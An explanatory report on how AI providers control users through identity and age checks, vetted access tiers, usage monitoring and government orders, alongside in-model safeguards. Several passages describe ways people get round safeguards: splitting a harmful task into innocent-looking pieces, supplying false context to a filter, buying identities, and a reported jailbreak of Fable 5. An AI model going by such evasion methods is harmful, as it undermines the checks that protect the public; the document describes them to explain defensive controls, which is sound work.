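# Non-technical controls on users and providers of AI services, and how they complement safeguards in the model

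## What counts as a non-technical control on an AI service

An AI service is an AI model that a company offers through an app, such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The provider is the company that develops the model or offers it as a service, and it keeps the model on its own machines. The user is a person or organisation with an account who sends text or files and gets answers back.

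Some people use AI services to cause harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes scams, blackmail and cyberattacks in which criminals used AI. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

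Providers and governments limit such harm in two ways. Model-level safeguards change what the model will produce, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Non-technical controls act on people and organisations, by restricting who gets an account, monitoring what accounts do, and requiring providers to register, report and submit to audit. These controls rely heavily on software, which may read a passport photograph or count the suspicious requests from an account, but they are called non-technical because they end in a decision about a person or an organisation. Companies generally plan for both kinds of measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, treats access measures and model-level measures as parts of one shared component.

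### One request, from sign-up to answer

For example, a bank hires a security tester to attack its systems and report the weak points. The tester asks an AI service to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. A criminal could send the same request word for word. Each of the following steps is in use at some provider, though not necessarily all at the same one.

The tester first registers, which usually means giving an email address and a means of payment and accepting the provider's acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with the model. The provider may then check identity by confirming that the person or organisation behind the account is who it claims to be. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty controls that operate while a model is in use, Ansari (2026) notes that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, collects identity documents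 and biometric data in defined circumstances. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider also assesses the customer's risk and continues to review the customer. The practice comes from finance, where its purpose was to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). According to Ansari, the large providers authenticate accounts and trace requests, but this falls short of KYC in the full regulatory sense.

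A provider may also restrict exploit writing through vetted access, which gives some capabilities only to users it has approved for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that advanced cybersecurity work with its Astra model would start with a small group of testers and then widen through a programme for defenders. The bank's tester would have to apply and might not be approved.

When the tester sends the request, a filter, usually a second and smaller AI model, may read it before the main model does. The main model then answers or refuses, and another filter may read the answer on its way to the tester. According to OpenAI's help page for its GPT-5.6 models, the customer sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and, after a delay, either the answer or a line stating that the service cannot show the content. For some flagged requests to its Fable models, Anthropic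 instead switches the conversation to a less capable model. Users whose legitimate defensive cybersecurity work is still blocked there can apply to a verification programme.

According to the same OpenAI help page, a high volume of recent requests that look risky can also trigger the extra checks, which may then run for a time on every request from that account, including those about cooking or tax. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can count against the same person in ChatGPT.

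Usage monitoring happens after the model has answered, and consists of reviewing activity across an account's sessions, or across accounts, to find misuse. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. Such review requires records, and Ansari gives the default retention of abuse-monitoring logs as 30 days at OpenAI and 90 days on Google's standard tier.

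A provider's response to what monitoring finds depends on how serious it is. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, describes escalating responses, from blocking or altering an answer, to ending the session and sending the material to a human reviewer, to contacting law enforcement in severe cases. The provider can also suspend the account. The last possible step is incident notification, which means telling an authority or another affected party about a harm, a near miss or a serious threat.

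### The safeguards in the model

The refusal and the filters in the tester's path belong to a larger family of model-level safeguards, which providers apply at different stages.

Before training, developers curate the data by removing harmful material so that the model never learns, for example, the details of weapons work. In unlearning, they retrain a finished model to suppress a dangerous ability. Both methods also limit the model's legitimate uses, since the virology that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines.

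Refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing what it knows. Developers show the model examples of requests to decline, or reward it for responses that human raters or other AI systems judge acceptable. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from plain refusals towards "safe completions", in which the model gives the safe part of an answer, such as a general explanation, and withholds the part that would enable harm. Adversarial training also trains the model to resist jailbreaks, which are requests that users disguise or rephrase to get around a refusal.

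Filters are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how the company revised one. Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, produced new training examples from those rules, and retrained the filter on those examples.

All of these can fail against a determined user. They also share a problem that better engineering would not remove, because they judge text, and the text often doesn't show whether a request is harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on the context, so any line the provider draws will frustrate some honest users and let some dishonest ones through. A system that infers the context from the conversation is easy to fool, because the user can supply false context. The paper proposes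 using context that is hard to fake, such as proof that the user works at a particular institution. For the bank's tester, a confirmed employer would be better evidence than any assurances typed into the chat.

A user can also divide a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which of its wires must touch. Neither question looks like theft, so a filter that reads one conversation at a time has little evidence of it, while someone reviewing the whole account has more because they can see both questions.

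### Controls in the software and controls in the procedure

The distinction between the two kinds of measure is older than today's services. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use risky models without giving them copies, as a middle course between publishing the models and withholding them. He compares this to laboratories that make DNA to order, where the customer gets the product without owning the machine and the laboratory screens the order.

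Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for rules on who may use an AI system and for what. Software-level use controls are built into the system itself, while procedural use controls are part of the process through which users get access. A developer that doesn't want its language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software-level control, but this would also make the model worse at answering harmless medical questions. It could instead use a procedural control, vetting users and turning away those who want the model for diagnosis. This would preserve the model's medical knowledge, but the developer would have to find out what users intend to do with it.

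His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could watch how customers used the model, cut off those who broke the rules, and change the rules later, without having to teach the model these categories.

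Shevlane adds another group, modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the system or building a copy without the restrictions. The other controls depend on this group, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the restrictions the developer built into it, and a user who can copy the model can pass it to people the developer never vetted.

### Where the line falls

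Non-technical controls on users correspond roughly to Shevlane's procedural use controls. Some measures combine software and procedure, and these can be classified by whether they apply to a single answer or to a user. A filter that blocks an answer regardless of who asked is a model-level safeguard. A system that flags an account for review is part of a non-technical control, even if it uses the same kind of classifier as the filter. A cap on the number of requests an account may send is also a non-technical control, because it restricts the account whatever the requests contain.

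One classifier can support both a safeguard on the model's answers and a control on its users. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts by whether its model should allow, monitor or block them. Blocking is the safeguard, and monitoring becomes a control on the user once someone uses it to draw conclusions about the account.

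OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify, because a judgement about the user changes how the model behaves. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests when the user carries a high-risk flag, and to follow stricter rules when the user is, or probably is, under 18. It makes most sense to treat the assessment of the account as a non-technical control, and the stricter refusal as a model-level safeguard that depends on it. An error in the assessment will therefore make the model strict with the wrong users.

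Other authors draw the line elsewhere, which matters to anyone comparing their lists:

- Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, writing for Google DeepMind, draw it at the edge of the model. Training the model to refuse falls on one side; monitoring and access restrictions both fall on the other, as "system-level" measures.
- Britain's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates safeguards that keep a person out of the system from those that restrain a person who is already in, and adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time.
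- Bengio and colleagues count the monitoring of user interactions as a technical safeguard but put user vetting and KYC checks among general risk management practices.

The same control can therefore appear as technical in one risk catalogue and as organisational in another. A risk catalogue is a structured list of AI risks or of measures against them.

### Controls on users and controls on providers

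In the tester's path, the provider applies non-technical controls to the user, from sign-up to account suspension. Other non-technical controls act on the provider, such as a duty to register with an authority, a review before a model's release, an outside audit, or an obligation to report incidents. The two kinds are often connected. Shevlane gives the analogy of alcohol sales, where the state forbids retailers to serve minors and retailers check customers' ages. A law requiring AI providers to check users' identities would work the same way.

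Controls on providers also answer the objection that controls on users let a private company decide who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane accepts this concern but argues that releasing the model to everyone would let people use it as they like without giving them any say over how others use it. He argues that the way to share the power is to put the provider under public rules. Another reason for controls on providers is practical. Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty controls he examined are already supported by commercial technology, but are ready to use only where the company running the model cooperates.

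A company can be both a user and a provider of AI services. For example, a firm might build a legal assistant on someone else's model and offer it to its own clients, and the original provider may never learn who those clients are. The rules on OpenAI's help page close one such gap by barring organisations with managed workspaces from extending trusted access to their customers.

Controls also differ in how they reduce harm. Prevention keeps a person from getting the capability. Deterrence leaves the capability available but makes abuse riskier, as when users know that records can be traced to their real names. Detection finds ongoing or past misuse, and response limits the damage. Many controls reduce harm in more than one of these ways, so the last column below lists only the main ones.

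| Control | Acts on | When it operates | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or KYC check | User | Before use; KYC continues during it | Prevention, deterrence |
| Vetted access | User | Before a capability opens | Prevention |
| Usage monitoring | User | During and after use | Detection |
| Limits and suspension | User | After a warning sign | Response |
| Incident notification | Provider, which must report | After a harm, near miss or threat | Response |
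| Registration, review and audit | Provider | Before release and at intervals | Prevention, detection |

### Why open-weight models escape most of these controls

Controls on users work because every request passes through the provider's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run, and use the model without the provider. These users have no account that the developer could suspend, and the developer can't monitor their sessions.

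The effects of refusal training and data curation are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. But Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove safeguards by retraining the model or deleting the code that enforces them, and that the developer cannot recall a release or make anyone install a correction. Sharing the files only with selected people helps less than it seems to because, as Shevlane points out, recipients can pass them on. He also considers licence keys and similar locks on local copies less secure than the equivalent controls on a hosted service.

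Some control remains with other companies. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which according to Bengio and colleagues hinders many casual wrongdoers but not someone determined to find another copy. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers and sells access to it is a provider, and can check and monitor its users like any other provider. Large models also need powerful computers, which many people rent. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers three measures a cloud company could take with these customers: confirming who they are, inspecting a targeted part of their activity for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual patterns of computation. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Looking for unusual patterns works only if misuse takes enough computing power to stand out, which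 is uncertain.

How much this matters depends on how good downloadable models are. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, within about a year anyone could download a model with a capability that a provider now reserves for approved users.

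## Registration and identity checks on users

To ban a customer or report one to the police, a provider needs some idea of who the customer is. At registration, it can collect anything from a working email address to a company's official documents. Stricter checks cost the provider more money, require more effort from users, and shut out more people who have done nothing wrong.

### What each kind of check establishes

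In an email check, the user clicks a link or copies a code from a message. This shows that someone can read a particular inbox. The check takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but anyone can open dozens of inboxes, so the provider can't tell whether two accounts belong to different people or whether the name on either is real.

A telephone check sends the code by text message instead. It proves more in countries where phone numbers are harder to get. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of buying text-message verification for a fake account on an online platform. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost about $1,000 with British numbers and $49,300 with Japanese ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and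 to photo ID rules, so much of a telephone check's strength depends on what the phone company has already checked.

A payment card works in a similar way, because the issuing bank has normally identified the holder. For no more than the ordinary processing fee, the provider can confirm that the card is valid and usually which country it comes from. The provider still doesn't know who is using the account, because people use stolen, borrowed and prepaid cards. Many users of free services never enter a card.

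For a document check, the user photographs a passport or similar ID and often takes a selfie, which must be live so that a stolen photograph won't pass. Software examines the document and compares the two faces. The check ties the account to a named person with a date of birth. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* cites a commercial service whose prices start at $2 per check. That is little for a paying customer, but checking all of OpenAI's some 800 million users at that price would have cost $1.6 billion. The user figure is from April 2025 and comes from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

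An organisation proves its identity with its legal name, address and registration number, and with evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for it. The provider can compare these with official registers, which takes longer and may need a human reviewer. A successful check shows that the organisation exists, but not which employees will use the account or who the organisation's customers are.

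None of these checks establishes intent. The bank's security tester and a criminal who sends the same request could both pass with their own genuine documents, particularly if the criminal has never been caught. Confirming identity still makes a ban harder to evade and gives investigators a name to start from, which may deter some misuse.

### What a bank does beyond checking identity

Banks try to get closer to intent by asking what an account is for and then watching whether the customer uses it that way. The US Treasury's 2016 rule on customer due diligence divides this work into four parts:

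- The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity. US rules ask for a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows who the customer really is, which is less than certainty.
- If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies the people behind it: anyone who owns at least a quarter of it, and someone who controls it.
- The bank finds out the nature and purpose of the relationship and draws up a risk profile.
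- It monitors the account, reports suspicious transactions and updates its information when the risk seems to have changed.

An AI provider or a cloud company that rents out computing power could follow the same steps. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, and possibly restricting users who often trigger the safety monitors. This last measure corresponds to the bank's continuing review.

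A bank's risk profile is harder to adapt to AI services. A bank can compare deposits with a customer's declared business, so a restaurant that deposits ten times its plausible takings stands out. An AI provider has only the customer's requests to judge by, and a software company might have an honest reason to ask about almost anything, including how to break into software. An AI provider's KYC check would therefore probably be more reliable at catching false claims about customers' identities than about their intentions.

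### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI launched a check called Verified Organization in April 2025. Biometric Update reported that it unlocked advanced models and extra capabilities on the company's developer platform. To verify an organisation, a person had to present their own government ID, issued by a country where OpenAI offered its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation.

OpenAI may have required identity verification partly to block developers from certain countries and to tie each developer to a single organisation. Analysts at the research firm Forrester inferred these aims in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*.

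By August 2026 OpenAI had separated business verification from identity verification, and a customer might need one or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the business check can include a search of company or tax records and a "compliance or risk screening". OpenAI also asks about the organisation's activities or its intended use of the service, much as a bank does to build a customer's risk profile. One person can complete the identity check for only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify several.

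Staff can't override a failed result, and OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions, but customers who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company also occasionally asks ordinary users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for documents and selfies in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a request: when a user accesses certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety or compliance measures. The company accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses scans, mobile driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. In June Anthropic told users to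 expect the check to take under five minutes. By August it had added a business check, which also requires the organisation's registration number.

The number of people affected is not entirely clear. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described the check as a way to appeal for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. According to the help page, users whose accounts have not been flagged may also be checked when they open certain capabilities. The privacy policy change that took effect on 8 July covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business plans and the developer platform have separate terms.

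An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic is the "data controller", meaning it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic says that its staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but that it doesn't copy the images or train models on them. Anthropic may have to disclose verification data if it receives a valid legal demand.

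On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The phone number or payment card a user registers with may suggest where they live, but a foreign national living in Ohio can have an American phone number and card. Many driving licences don't show citizenship either. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since amended its privacy policy to say that it may collect nationality and citizenship data, presumably because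 of the order.

If a provider collects users' nationality and then suspends an account without explanation, neither the user nor an outsider can tell a justified ban from discrimination. In October 2026 several holders of Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they completed the identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on the news site Meduza, describes a paying subscriber with a four-year visa for New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The subscriber reported getting no explanation. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One user shared an unauthenticated message that attributed the suspension to signals of policy violations. Anthropic's published guidance doesn't name Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension, and nobody has shown that it was the cause.

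### Age checks on chatbots

An age check requires less information than an identity check, because the provider needs to know only whether the user is old enough. Anthropic requires users of the Claude app to confirm at sign-up that they are at least 18, and it disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. A user can recover a disabled account by verifying their age through a company called Yoti, with a selfie from which software estimates age, a photo of an ID, or Yoti's own app. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti deletes the images once it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail.

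ChatGPT gives teenagers a more restricted version, so OpenAI has to sort its users by age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates age from how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were annoyed at having to provide more personal details because of such mistakes.

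Legislators are making such checks compulsory. A group of new Californian laws extends age checks to chatbots (McConvey, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, September 2026).

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer et al., 2026) reviews four approaches to age assurance: verification from documents, estimation from a face, inference from behaviour, and parental control or consent. It finds that all four have side effects and recommends a graduated hierarchy, weighing each approach's effectiveness against the privacy loss, exclusion and censorship it causes. Circumvention limits all four, and low acceptance makes this worse because users who resent a check have more reason to look for a way around it.

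The age-verification laws that many US states have passed for pornography sites suggest how much circumvention to expect. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared internet searches in states with and without such laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by about 48%. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by about 24%. Search data can't separate minors from adults, so the study doesn't show how many children the laws kept out, but it suggests that many people who meet a check go to a competitor without one. A chatbot user can do the same, or download an open-weight model.

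### Real-name rules in China and South Korea

China has made identity checks a general duty. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or a company's registration code, and to block unverified users from publishing through the service. A mobile number can be enough because Chinese phone companies register each SIM card to a named person and, since December 2019, have scanned the faces of new customers. The draft of China's later rules on generative AI also contained a real-name clause. The government dropped it from the final version of August 2023 but left the older duties in force.

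South Korea offers better evidence of what a real-name rule achieves, because its government measured the results and its courts reviewed them. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, typically by checking their resident registration number, which every citizen has. People could still write under a nickname, so the rule relied on them knowing that the authorities could trace them. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

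The Korea Communications Commission put the resulting fall in malicious comments at about 0.9 percentage points, but Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University analysed posts in a discussion forum and found a significant overall drop in abusive behaviour. The websites had also accumulated a great deal of personal data. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two services run by SK Communications, in a country of some 50 million people. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. The judges saw no clear reduction in illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that the rule hindered foreigners who had no registration number.

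The Korean rule is only loosely comparable to identity checks on AI services, because it covered public speech and targeted a common, fairly minor offence. Someone planning a serious crime has more to fear from being traced than someone posting insults, but also more reason to use another person's identity. The data breach is more directly relevant, because any service that collects identity data on a large scale risks one.

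### How much crime bank checks stop

Banks have far more experience of checking customers than AI companies do, but the measured results are poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy has less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

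These figures count money that the authorities caught, not launderers who never managed to open an account. That makes them a poor measure of deterrence, which is much of what an AI provider would hope for from an identity check. They also reflect the work of the police and courts, where a case can fail even though the bank did its job.

For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable company. They wrote to some 3,700 firms that register companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, but in 48% of replies the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. An AI provider that accepts company papers as proof of an organisation may therefore be relying on an identity check that was never done.

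### Objections and replies

Critics of identity checks worry first about privacy. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, raised this concern about the selfies, from which software can derive a template of the user's facial geometry. Illinois law gives scans of face geometry special protection as biometric data, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. Anthropic replies that it collects the minimum and uses it only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. Checking fewer people would answer the concern better. Lueks and colleagues interpret European data protection law as making document checks disproportionate for most low-risk services, while allowing them where the risk is higher. By that standard, a provider could justify requiring a passport for help with writing an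 exploit, but not for help with a cover letter.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. Many of those users had submitted the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. Deleting the images promptly removes most of the risk from a breach, and both Yoti's checks for Claude and Persona's age checks for ChatGPT work that way. PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* quotes OpenAI as saying that it learns the user's age information but never sees the ID. Records from full identity checks are harder to protect this way, because Persona has to keep Anthropic's verification records for some time if staff are to consult them in an appeal.

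Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have only a digital or temporary document, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse. Losing one advanced feature harms a user less than losing the whole service, which is a reason to favor OpenAI's practice of leaving existing access in place. A face estimate can replace the document in an age check, but identity checks have no equally simple substitute. A university or employer could perhaps vouch for its own members.

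The loss of anonymity is harder to answer, because the check is meant to make users traceable. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their sexuality and their politics, and some won't do so once the provider has seen their passport. Lueks and colleagues point out that German law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically feasible and reasonable. Keeping the ID with a separate company helps a little, but a provider that can look up the record can still connect the name to the conversations. The provider could avoid much of the harm by leaving ordinary conversation open to unverified users and asking for names only for access to dangerous capabilities.

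Finally, criminals can borrow or buy an identity. A live selfie stops someone who has merely stolen a passport, but not someone who pays the passport's owner to complete the check and hand over the account. Limiting each person to one account at least makes the fraud harder to repeat, though a criminal who needs only one account has to recruit only one person. With that limit, if every account had required a live selfie and the software had caught the fakes, whoever ran the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026 would have had to recruit about 24,000 people.

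## Access to dangerous capabilities for vetted users only

Once a provider knows who its users are, it can open a dangerous capability to those who show that they need it for legitimate work. OpenAI published a demonstration of this with GPT-5.5, in which a user asked for a working attack on a publicly known flaw in web software. The model declined and offered defensive help under the default settings, but wrote the attack for an approved user.

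### How a user gets and keeps permission

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the company's safeguards against hacking for approved security professionals. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers work such as malware analysis but not exploit development. If the bank's tester wants to write exploits under the program, the tester's firm has to apply.

The firm verifies its identity, describes its work and sends evidence of its profession. Either an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw is enough evidence. A smaller firm with neither can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, proof that two of its testers hold offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers links to public registries over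 screenshots because its staff can check the registries independently.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays. Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to test a bank's systems needs a further approval. Its staff may then use Claude and give the bank a finished report, but the bank's employees may not prompt the model themselves.

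The firm must then make sure that only the right people use the access. Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing. Up to 75 people may use this tier, all from the team named in the application. If the firm exceeds the limit on Anthropic's developer platform, everyone there loses access until the firm complies. OpenAI requires individual applicants to its equivalent programme to own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login.

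Both companies require approved users to meet new security requirements to keep their access. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to get a security key or lose access. Anthropic's lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to sign in, on 15 December. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

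### A virologist and an unverified user

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* describes a design in which the provider of an AI service sorts knowledge into categories by risk and sets a level of verification for each. It illustrates the design with the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A virologist who works on vaccines might ask this, and so might an account holder who has verified nothing. In the paper's example, anyone can get basic knowledge about pathogens, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification.

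The model starts to answer both users. A classifier labels the answer high-risk, and the system looks up each user's credentials. The virologist is certified to handle dangerous pathogens, so they get the answer. The other user gets a message explaining which verification is missing. If the classifier had been less certain, the system could have kept fuller logs and run an additional safety review before showing the answer.

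Some questions look too innocent to block, but an attacker could use a series of them to work out how to hide a virus from the immune system. If the provider refuses such questions by default, the attacker needs a real credential as well as clever wording, but a student who only wants to understand a lecture needs a credential too.

The paper's cost estimate of under $2 per user covers only the identity check at the middle level. Checking a biosafety certification would probably cost more, because the documents differ between countries and someone has to confirm they are genuine.

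The paper also estimates that, even if every question about pathogens required verification, the design would slow down only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one existing type of filter refuses roughly 0.5% by mistake. The 0.85% is a small share for the provider, but it could include most of a virologist's questions.

How much users lose depends on when the provider asks for verification. If it asks only where it would otherwise refuse, users with credentials get answers they would not have had, and no other honest user is worse off. This need not reduce safety if the credentials are hard to fake. If the provider also asks for verification before giving answers that are now freely available, it inconveniences people who could already get them. The paper argues that this is worthwhile for pathogen biology, partly because leading models had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists in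 a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

The design depends on sorting answers reliably. The paper offers three ways to do this, none of them tested for this purpose. A provider could train separate models with different knowledge, which would be secure but might require dozens of models. It could confine each sensitive subject to its own module within one model and detect when that module activates, but this is still theoretical. Or it could adapt its existing filters, although a filter weaker than the main model may miss a disguised answer.

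### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access, another proposal from 2025, aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers in cybersecurity. Its premise is that refusing everyone harms defenders most, because attackers can turn to downloadable models, steal an advanced model or build their own.

The developer first assesses what a model could do for attackers and for defenders. It then sets a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source software, and considers who could help achieve it. It favours candidates who can handle the model securely and whose work many other people depend on.

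The developer then decides how widely to offer the capability. It promotes low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, and may even publish the model. For medium-risk capabilities, it selects and vets users and monitors what they do. It offers the most dangerous capabilities only to a few defenders, or in the extreme case keeps them to itself and governments. A government could then use the model to attack other organisations' systems at their request, so that those organisations learn their weaknesses without using the model themselves.

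Many people depend on rural hospitals and small water companies, but these organizations often lack the staff to use such a tool safely. Differential access would help them mostly indirectly, by giving priority to software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many customers.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic put a similar idea into practice on 7 April 2026, when *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

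Anthropic's reason for giving only vetted users access to Mythos Preview was that the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is strong evidence that the access helped defenders, but it doesn't show how many attacks the project prevented, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair.

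On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

OpenAI built its programme around applications from the start. In April it released GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version specialised for security work, to customers who passed KYC and identity checks, according to CyberScoop. The programme is now called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals on some general models, while Red also gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. The tiers of the two companies are now similar:

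| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
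| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development |

Vetted access in biology is at an earlier stage. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause researchers a lot of friction. In August 2026 Anthropic was still blocking professional biology and drug development questions on its Fable models, and was working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists.

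### The government takes over the list

In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use the most capable models. Its 12 June order restricting foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order also created problems for companies that used the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach export rules without sending anything abroad, if a foreign employee used a controlled model or the company's software passed that employee's requests to one.

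The government cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for the model. It amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it had identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

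Officials had also grown concerned more broadly after Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could use against critical networks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic's chief executive of alarming Washington but accepted that the warning had some truth.

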